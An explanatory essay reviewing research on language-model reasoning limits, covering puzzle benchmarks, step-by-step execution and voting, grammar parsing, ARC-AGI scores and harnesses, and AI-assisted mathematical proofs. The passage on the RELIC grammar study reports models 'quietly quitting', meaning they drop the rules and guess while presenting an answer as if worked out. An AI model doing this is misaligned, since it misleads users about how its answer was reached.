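Khan and colleagues made a similar comparison with River Crossing. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed on the puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat, and it sometimes labeled such puzzles "logically impossible". It solved them when it could run Python. Both o4-mini and the conventional model GPT-4o wrote a breadth-first search, a program that examines every position one move from the start, then every position two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal.

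With 20 pairs and a boat for four, that search was too slow. GPT-4o devised a plausible shortcut, used Python to carry it out, and presented a solution that broke the rules. o4-mini's first shortcut was also wrong, but it ran a simulation, detected the failure and switched to sending pairs across together. The researchers conclude that Apple had measured the handicap of working without tools.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study how models reason, and that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compare the ban on code to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The teacher could get the answer from software but wants to know whether the students understand. Marcus uses the same analogy in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He counts success with code as support for his long-held view that neural networks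 need to work with symbolic programs.

Both sides have a point. To write a program that solves the puzzle, a model has to choose a method and express it correctly, but the computer does the searching and keeps track of the position. A model that lists the moves has to do all of this itself. Success with code is therefore evidence that the model can choose a good method, but little evidence that it can search by itself. A person who wrote a correct program for a 15-disc puzzle would get credit for understanding it, even if they couldn't write out the moves without a mistake.

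A model can recall the Tower of Hanoi program almost word for word, so Lawsen's result is weak evidence of reasoning. o4-mini's change of method after a failed simulation is better evidence, though it is a single case. A stronger test would change the rules, for example by banning direct moves between the first and third pegs. The standard program would then make illegal moves, and the shortest solution for n discs would take 3ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that understands the recursion should be able to adapt the program.

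### Marcus's knockout blow and Chan's reply

Marcus saw the Apple study as confirming an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise well to cases that resemble their training data but break down on others. In his view, success with six discs gives an "illusion of mastery" that disappears by eight, so users can't know in advance which problems a model will handle. He notes that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957 and that a bright, patient child can learn it. He concludes that anyone who needs an algorithm to run reliably should use a conventional program.

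Marcus concedes a weakness in the argument, which is that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, and the Apple study didn't test any people for comparison. He answers that people invented computers to avoid such mistakes, and that a generally intelligent machine should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. It is reasonable to want that from a machine, but making these mistakes doesn't show that a model can't reason, since by that standard most people couldn't either.

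In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed Lawsen's comment as an "error-ridden joke" and maintained that the core result was basically correct. He is right that token limits don't explain the failures with eight discs, but the replication fits his own explanation less well. An eight-disc Tower of Hanoi must be far more common in training data than a river crossing with 100 pairs, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the first and solved the second. Resemblance to the training data therefore can't be the only factor, unless it includes similar methods as well as similar puzzles.

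Chan rejects the assumption that a system either reasons in general or only repeats what it has memorised. In The Decoder's summary of his argument, people catch balls using learned heuristics, rules of thumb that work well enough with limited time and memory, rather than by solving the equations of motion. On this view, learning can progress from memorised examples to shallow rules of thumb and then to widely applicable rules. A model's reliance on heuristics therefore does not show that it cannot reason, and its reasoning should be judged by how far those heuristics carry over to new problems.

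A model capable of general reasoning could therefore still fail with eight discs, but this doesn't show that the models tested have that ability. As evidence that they understand the Tower of Hanoi, Chan points out that they can explain the method, write the program and suggest shorter ways to give the answer. This is good evidence for that puzzle, but the evidence is much weaker for River Crossing. Changing "husbands" to "agents" was enough to lower the models' success there, which suggests that they rely on a heuristic that depends on the names in the puzzle and doesn't carry over very far.

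### Newer models on the same puzzles

The models in the Apple study are now well out of date. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Checker Jumping and water jugs. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview as well as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy was still high on small puzzles but fell rapidly, and often abruptly, beyond a certain size, with drops that often exceeded 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

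Utsho and colleagues assume that a model with a real algorithm would get worse gradually, so they read an abrupt fall as a sign of brittle heuristics. For the Tower of Hanoi, this inference fails under their own formula for slips. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will solve 60% of nine-disc puzzles, 36% of ten-disc puzzles and only 2% of twelve-disc puzzles. This looks like a collapse when plotted against the number of discs, but the model is equally reliable on every move. The curve is steep because each added disc doubles the number of moves.

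A sudden drop in accuracy as a puzzle gets larger is more informative when the number of moves required grows slowly, as in River Crossing. It is most informative when the first mistakes also come earlier than random slips in single moves would predict. Later systems that split Tower of Hanoi into single moves have completed more than a million moves, so eight discs is not a permanent limit.

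## Carrying out a given procedure over many steps

Supplying the algorithm did not help the models in the Apple study, possibly because they already knew it. The Tower of Hanoi is also an awkward test of how reliably a model can follow instructions, because the recursive method requires the solver to keep track of several half-finished subproblems. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) introduces a task that involves no planning, no search and no solution a model could remember.

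The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a random whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The list of words serves as the plan, so the model only has to carry it out. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. If the next words are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total falls to −39.

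### How accuracy per step limits the length of a task

Sinha and colleagues use the formula for independent slips, pⁿ, to find the horizon length H, the number of steps at which the chance of a perfect run falls to 50%:

pᴴ = 0.5

H × ln p = ln 0.5

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives the 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999 in the earlier Tower of Hanoi example. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can manage. The paper's title refers to the fact that a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like slow progress on a test of single steps but makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

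In the first experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and had to give the new total without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. By the formula, a model that stayed at 99% accuracy per turn would last 69 turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, lasted fewer than 15. That corresponds to an average accuracy of no more than about 95.5% per turn.

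Some of these errors were only formatting mistakes. For example, Qwen3-8B wrote "39 + 51 = 90" to gain working space when the prompt allowed only the total. The researchers estimated such failures at around 10% and counted them as errors.

To find out which part of the task caused the errors, Sinha and colleagues tested the parts separately. The models were almost perfect at looking up words and at adding two numbers, even over many turns. When the prompt gave them the numbers and they only had to keep the total, their accuracy declined slowly, but it declined much faster when they also had to look up each number. So the models could do each part of the procedure but could not reliably combine them. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones could already do a single turn.

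### Do errors lead to more errors?

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. This may be because long texts are harder for a model to use, or because a model that has made mistakes becomes more likely to make others. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

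Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length matters. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect under the same conditions. But all of these models got worse as the researchers added errors to the history, and greater size did not prevent this. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn to continue text with whatever is most likely to come next, which after a list of wrong totals may be another wrong total.

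Self-conditioning can't explain the first error in a run, because until then there are no errors in the history. So Qwen3-32B's perfect runs were short for some other reason. Self-conditioning also can't explain the early first mistakes in the Apple study, unless Claude had already made an error in the reasoning it wrote before its answer.

Reasoning models didn't have this weakness. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. They also didn't refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect, but showing one of them only the most recent turns reduced it.

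Thinking also greatly increased the number of words a model could handle in a single turn. Without written reasoning, no model could reliably add more than six. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 and be right at least 80% of the time. The limit was 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one in about 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in about 540.

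A transformer could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in one pass, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test by having the models multiply a chain of 2 × 2 matrices, which is harder to do in one pass. The pattern was similar. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices.

### A million moves, decided by vote

A model can complete longer tasks if it makes fewer errors or if something catches the errors it makes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used the second approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, and made a new call for every move. Each call received the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

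Several calls voted on each move. The program kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other, and then made that move. To see why this suppresses errors, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that there is only one competing wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer three ahead, and reverse every vote. The new sequence ends with the right answer three ahead. It has three more right votes and three fewer wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))³ times as likely. This holds for every such sequence. With a required lead of k votes, the chance that the right answer wins is therefore

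pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

GPT-4.1-mini made an error on roughly one move in a thousand when it kept its answers short. At that rate, if a move needs a lead of three votes to win (k = 3), a wrong move wins about one time in a billion, and the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, the model would have a 50% chance of getting past move 693. If it made an error on one move in a hundred, a lead of three votes would give it about a 34% chance of finishing, and a lead of four would raise that to 99%. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task.

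The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. However, the researchers had supplied almost everything except the individual moves. They divided the task into steps, and every prompt contained a complete rule for choosing the next move:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disc, move that disc one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disc.

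This rule is easier to follow than the recursive method in the Apple study, because it requires no memory beyond the previous move. The result is strong evidence that a small model can execute a clear rule. The experiment did not test whether the model could devise one, because Meyerson and colleagues wanted to study execution separately from what they call insight. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, they also let the model divide up the problem, and with enough votes it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers.

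When Claude saw each move in isolation, its error rate stayed about the same as the number of discs grew. This supports the view that its early mistakes on larger puzzles came from how it approached a long answer.

### When the votes go wrong together

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but Meyerson and colleagues found that they were not entirely independent. One move needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top, and in that position the model often read one of the lists from the wrong end, so it took disc 14 to be on top instead of disc 2 and put disc 13 on that peg. In the examples the researchers print, the wrong answers give this same move but record the new position differently, which split the wrong votes.

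Before counting the votes, the program also rejected overlong answers and any position that didn't contain each of the 20 discs exactly once. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. In one of them, the model treated disc 2 as movable even though disc 1 was on top of it, listed three legal moves when the rule allowed only one, and repeated itself until it reached the output limit. Rejecting these answers and positions reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

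*LEAD* found that shared errors can be common on a few moves. The researchers gave models a full strategy for Checker Jumping and, as in the million-move experiment, used a separate call for each move. The models almost never made an error on most moves, but they were wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting lowers accuracy on those moves. If each vote has a 40% chance of going to the right answer and otherwise goes to a single wrong one, the right answer will be the first to lead by three votes only 23% of the time.

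The models usually chose the right move but made errors when writing out the new position, which could contain a long row of identical pieces. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to leave out one red checker, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. The Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disc has its own number. The researchers suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test this.

To fix this, they had the model look ahead. If the first votes on a move disagreed, the program prompted the model for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discarded any sequence that contradicted the move already made and counted the remaining predictions as votes. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, solved the whole puzzle.

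| Checkers of each colour | One call per move | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Lookahead worked because a move could be hard from one starting point and easy from another. On its hardest move with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right half the time starting from that position and every time starting two moves earlier. Isolating each step keeps the model from seeing its earlier errors, but it also removes context that the model can use. Lookahead was more reliable than voting alone but used more tokens. On the 195-move puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with lookahead and 1.5 million with voting alone.

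The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because it left out the filter that Meyerson and colleagues had used. A missing or extra checker changes the number of pieces on the board, so a program could have rejected most of these errors before the vote by counting the pieces, though real tasks may not allow such a simple check.

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle for 14 or 16 checkers of each colour, but rarely or never for 13, 15 or 17. A model that lacked the procedure would not succeed at 16, and one that made random slips would not do so much better at 16 than at 13. The errors must depend on how the model handles rows of particular lengths, which has little to do with the puzzle's logic.

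### Applying a grammar the model has never seen

The prompts in these experiments specified exactly what to do at each step. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supplied a set of rules but left the models to work out how to apply them. Each prompt contained a string of symbols and a randomly generated grammar, which is a list of rules for replacing symbols. The model had to say whether the grammar could produce the string.

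A small grammar might have the rules S → A B, A → C D and B → E F, plus rules that turn C, D, E and F into the words t43, t51, t66 and t72. Starting from S, these rules give A B, then C D E F, then "t43 t51 t66 t72". They can't produce "t51 t43 t66 t72". In larger grammars, many rules can apply to the same symbol, so the solver has to consider alternatives.

A standard method works upwards from short pieces of the string to longer ones, recording which symbols can produce each piece. It has to consider every way of cutting every piece in two. A string of 5 words has 20 cuts, one of 10 has 165 and one of 50 has 20,825, and the solver has to compare each cut with the rules.

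The researchers generated 200 grammars, with up to 500 rules that replace one symbol with two, and strings of up to 50 words. They tested eight models in April and May 2025. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4% overall, o4-mini 59.2% and GPT-4.1 53.9%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them scored about the same as guessing on the largest grammars. Accuracy dropped fastest as strings grew from 5 to 15 words.

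The models' written reasoning helps explain the drop. With short strings, GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions often tried to derive the string from the rules, and sometimes did so correctly. As the strings got longer, the models increasingly judged them by superficial features such as length. In one case, a model rejected a string for lacking a word that wasn't in the grammar. Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the reasoning, and found that the share of answers based on the rules peaked early and then fell quickly. That share probably overstates how well the models followed the rules, since an answer could count as rule-based and still contain mistakes.

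The models' token counts also peaked at around a tenth of the limit and then declined, much as in the Apple study, even though the models needed to write more. OpenAI doesn't reveal the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts followed the same curve, and the researchers conclude that these models had started guessing too. They call this "quiet quitting" because a user who sees only the answer can't tell that the model has stopped applying the rules.

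Giving up is reasonable for the longest strings, since writing out 20,825 comparisons would take hundreds of thousands of tokens. But accuracy was already falling at 10 or 15 words, where there are only a few hundred cuts and the models had most of their token allowance left. This looks like a poor choice of strategy by models that had a better one available. Parsing is a standard topic in computer science and only the grammars were new, so this isn't evidence that the models could have invented the method.

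### Logic formulas of increasing depth

Malek and colleagues found a similar decline with randomly generated logic formulas. The model had to decide which of four assignments of true and false made a formula true, so guessing would score 25%. With 16 different propositions, o1 got every answer right when the formulas had up to 4 levels of nesting, 73% right with up to 8 levels and 35% with up to 12.

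Slips alone could produce most of this decline, because each level can double the size of the formula. If every operation joins two parts, a formula has up to 15 operations at 4 levels, 255 at 8 and 4,095 at 12. A model that made one error in a thousand operations would evaluate formulas of these sizes correctly about 99%, 77% and 2% of the time, and could still guess when it failed. But Malek and colleagues also saw models looking for shortcuts to eliminate options, and these worked only on small formulas. We can't tell from an accuracy curve whether a model worked through 4,095 operations and slipped or stopped after 50 and guessed.

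Limits on answer length do not explain all such declines either. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generated new algorithmic problems and left out any whose solution would not fit within a model's output limit. Accuracy still fell sharply on the harder problems. Without tools such as code execution, overall accuracy was about 17% lower for GPT-5 and about 44% lower for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. The smaller model probably gained more from tools because it was less reliable at carrying out the steps itself, although a program can also do the work of searching for a solution.

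### A missing procedure or an unreliable one?

A model has a procedure but carries it out unreliably if it can do each step in isolation and gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Voting over more samples will then improve its results, and so will a small gain in accuracy per step. The running totals and the Tower of Hanoi both fit this description. If a model lacks the procedure, voting won't help because the right answer isn't the most common one, and the model should start failing at the smallest cases it can't guess or remember.

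The two small Gemma 3 models in the grammar experiment may have lacked a procedure for the task. They scored no better than guessing overall, and training them on grammars with the correct answers made no significant difference. But that training taught them to answer yes or no immediately, and a single forward pass may not be enough to parse a string. They might have learned more from examples that included the derivations.

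In Checker Jumping, GPT-5.2 could choose the right move and usually write down the result, but in certain positions it made the same copying error so consistently that more votes did not help. With 17 checkers of each colour, even 17 unanimous votes were often wrong.

The larger models' failures on grammars are also hard to classify, because a model that abandons a method has neither lost it nor made a mistake in applying it. Researchers could test whether a model is abandoning its method by requiring it to write out every cut of a 10-word string. If its accuracy recovered, it had been stopping too early. If it still failed, its intermediate errors would show whether it was making random mistakes or had never understood how to combine the rules.

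## Puzzles new to the model: ARC-AGI and open mathematical problems

Most of the puzzles so far came with their rules. In ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019, the solver has to work out the rule before applying it. Each task shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, then one more grid to which the solver must make the same change. Models usually receive the grids as numbers that stand for colours. A very small task might look like this, with 0 for an empty cell:

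```
Example 1            Example 2                Test
0 0 0    0 4 0       2 0 0 0    2 2 2 2       0 0 0 0
0 4 0 →  4 4 4       0 0 0 0 →  2 0 0 0       0 0 7 0 →  ?
0 0 0    0 4 0       0 0 0 0    2 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
                     0 0 0 0    2 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
```

In the first example, a coloured cell seems to spread to its four neighbours. In the second, it fills its whole row and column, and this rule also fits the first example. The answer to the test is therefore a grid with 7s all along the second row and third column. Real tasks have grids of up to 30 × 30 cells and less obvious rules.

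Remembered answers should be of little use on ARC-AGI tasks, because each task has its own rule and official scores come from tasks that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, keeps private. The rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. Two people who tried the private tasks of the first test, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

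### Stored programs and new ones

According to Chollet, a conventional language model has learned a vast number of small programs from its training data, perhaps including one that extends a line and one that copies a colour. He argues that it can retrieve a program that suits a familiar problem but can't combine several into a new program for a new problem, which is what an ARC task requires. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the latest test in the series, applies this limit to models that answer without a chain of thought. Developers made such models much larger between 2019 and 2024, but ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for them, and the newest such models still did badly on it in March 2026.

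In December 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" on ARC-AGI-1 by OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The result is consistent with Chollet's account, because o3 wrote a long chain of thought before answering. ARC Prize (2025) describes a chain of thought as a program in ordinary language that the model can revise as it works. On that reading, o3 could put together new programs and the earlier models could not. Chollet did not conclude that general intelligence had arrived. He wrote that month that people would know it had arrived when they could no longer create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

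The claim that this limit now applies only to some language models is testable, and the poor scores of models without a chain of thought support it. Narrowing the claim can still look like moving the goalposts, since the limit once applied to language models in general.

### From static grids to games

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complicated. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that o3 solved 3% of the tasks. As of December 2025, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

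ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of 135 short games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid, presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and sees what changes. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. Later levels add mechanisms to the ones from earlier levels.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the model takes *a*, the model scores

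(h / a)²

for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and testers stop the run at five times as many. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
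| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | see below |

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November figures for the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both November 2026). ARC Prize's list also includes a score of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize doesn't label the setup, but the score is so far above 79% that it probably came from an adapted setup.

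ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This is true in the limited sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level, which was ARC Prize's condition for keeping it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A model that scores 100% is therefore well ahead of a typical person by this measure.

### Why the early models failed

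The scoring makes very low results hard to interpret. A model would get about 0.8% if it finished the first two levels of every five-level game at the slowest permitted pace, or if it played one game in 125 perfectly and failed the rest. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* is more informative than the scores alone because it goes through 160 recorded games by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

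In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered how to turn the container by step 4 and how to dip it by step 6, but it never combined the two.

Both models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and wasted its moves testing that idea. Models made a similar mistake on the altered riddles, using the wrong method because the problem looked familiar. Chollet's account predicts this error, since the model retrieved a stored program that didn't fit.

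Winning a level could even make later play worse. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets until the run ended.

### What the adapted setup supplied

Some of these failures may have had a simpler cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part.

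OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one action to the next and summarised the record when it grew too long, instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. The model was the same in both runs, so the difference can't come from its training. The models in the sliding-tile experiment had a handicap similar to the original settings.

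ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a fair comparison between companies needs one standard setup without special settings. It later began publishing both results. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize maintains that a truly general system should be able to manage with the standard setup, deciding for itself what to write down.

The adapted scores are better evidence of whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules, because the adapted setup contains no hints about the games and the people in ARC Prize's tests could also remember what they had been thinking. The standard scores also depend on how well a model takes notes. But comparisons over time require the same setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this point about GPT-6 Astra's widely quoted 99.9%. The score comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%, which is still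 a very large improvement in two months.

In its notes, GPT-6 Astra recorded positions, rules and plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Under the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 35.2% under the standard setup. With effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably comes from a fuller record of the game. The model could still reason in its visible notes, so this result doesn't show that it can do without a chain of thought.

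The same model never opened a gate in the mazes with unexplained switches. Judging by these scores, it can learn hidden rules from experience, so the pictures and the short memory in that experiment are more likely causes of the failure.

### Did developers train on similar puzzles?

ARC Prize suspects that training on similar tasks inflated scores on the first two tests. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC tasks use these colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, so the model must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training.

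That is unsurprising, because many ARC tasks are public, and it doesn't show that the private ones leaked. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a subtler possibility, in which a developer has a model invent millions of tasks in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. The private tasks would still be new, but most would be close to something in the training data. ARC Prize can't tell whether anyone did this deliberately or how much it would have helped.

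Newer scores fit this suspicion without proving it. Several models that do well on ARC-AGI-2 do very badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. If a high ARC-AGI-2 score reflected a general ability to discover rules, one might expect these models to do better on ARC-AGI-3. However, the ARC-AGI-3 games also require exploration and a long memory, which could explain the gap by themselves.

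ARC-AGI-3 was designed to make such training less useful. Only 25 of the games are public, and the private ones rely on largely different mechanisms. To check novelty, its designers tested whether one program could solve two games while being less than half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too alike.

A developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games, and ARC Prize could not detect this. There is also a small risk of a leak, because the semi-private games pass through the servers of the company whose model is being tested. Practice on other games could not give a model the rules of a private one, but it could help the model learn to explore, form a guess and test it. How far those skills extend beyond small games with fixed rules is a separate question, and ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

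Handmade strategies are a more serious concern, because a person may have done the hard part. Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build software around existing models, using three of the public games, and then tried it on the others. With one program, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the program, which had happened to suit the first game. Official scores therefore exclude results obtained with software that people designed for ARC-AGI-3.

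### The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Open mathematical problems have no known solutions that could leak into a model's training data. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis's conjecture about quantum computers, which had been open since 2008.

Aaronson and Ambainis studied computers that answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits, and counted how many times the computers look at the string. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many bits. Aaronson and Ambainis suspected that, on most strings, a quantum computer could never need exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one.

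After T looks, the probability that the quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits, with a degree of at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. The conjecture concerns the influence of each bit on such a polynomial. To find a bit's influence, one flips it, squares the resulting change and averages over all possible strings. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example with four bits:

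f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so x₄ has an influence of 0.25. Flipping x₃ always changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and has no effect when x₂ is 0, so its influence, averaged over both cases, is 0.02.

The conjecture states that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the polynomial and d its degree. The number of bits makes no difference. If this is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one:

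1. Find the most influential bit and read it.
2. Put its value into the polynomial, which now has one bit fewer.
3. Repeat until no remaining bit has much influence.

By then the polynomial hardly varies, so its average is a good estimate of the quantum computer's probability of outputting yes. The number of bits read grows only as a fixed power of T.

PSI ran its own research system, which used instances of a non-public Anthropic model. The system produced a complete proof on the third day. PSI then had it work on related problems, and it improved the result twice while doing so.

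Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a formal proof, accepted both the first proof and the final version. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people care about. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that PSI formalised the original conjecture as well as its main theorem. The formal version of the conjecture is far shorter than the proof and easier for a person to check. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August also read the whole argument and wrote an exposition of it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) had not yet understood the proof but accepted it because Lean had verified it and these researchers had read it. A 2019 attempt at a proof had turned out to contain a mistake.

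The proof draws on earlier ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. The four readers wrote that it brings everything together "in a rather magical way". The system retrieved known techniques, as mathematicians do, but it combined them into an argument that specialists had sought for years, including some who had built their research around the problem. According to Chollet's account, conventional models could not produce this kind of new combination.

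### How many open problems

The conjecture is one of many open problems solved recently. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. The solved problems now include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with internal Claude models on 20 November.

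Counterexamples, which AI systems could find by trying many candidates, made up about a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share in the results that OpenAI released in October (78 of 372). Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by argument, which can't be done by trying cases one by one.

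The idea that such systems only return stored answers is therefore no longer tenable, although they may still be retrieving methods and combining them.

These successes are poor evidence of reliability, however. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems. The 372 results cover roughly 9% of them, and only 63% of the results are full solutions. An open problem only needs to be solved once, and failed attempts don't count against the proof. That standard is far too generous for a short puzzle, and leading models still get easy questions wrong when they have to be right every time.

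### The model and the system around it

A system can be much better than the model inside it. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000. A system that makes 3,000 attempts and checks each one with Lean will find a valid proof about 95% of the time, and the check will show which attempt succeeded. Someone who asks the model once will almost certainly get a wrong proof, and may not notice.

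ARC tasks allow a partial check of the same kind, because any proposed rule has to reproduce the examples. The company Poetiq built a system that repeatedly proposes, tests and revises solutions. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% without changing the model's weights, but it also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Whether Gemini 3 Pro could search for a rule in late 2025 depends on whether the search has to take place within its own chain of thought.

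Some mathematical results did not need an elaborate system. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's October results took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. They think this rules out the teams of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. Much of the searching must have happened in the model's own reasoning. Still, even the low estimate of a million tokens is about 35 times what GPT-6 Astra wrote for an average Sudoku.

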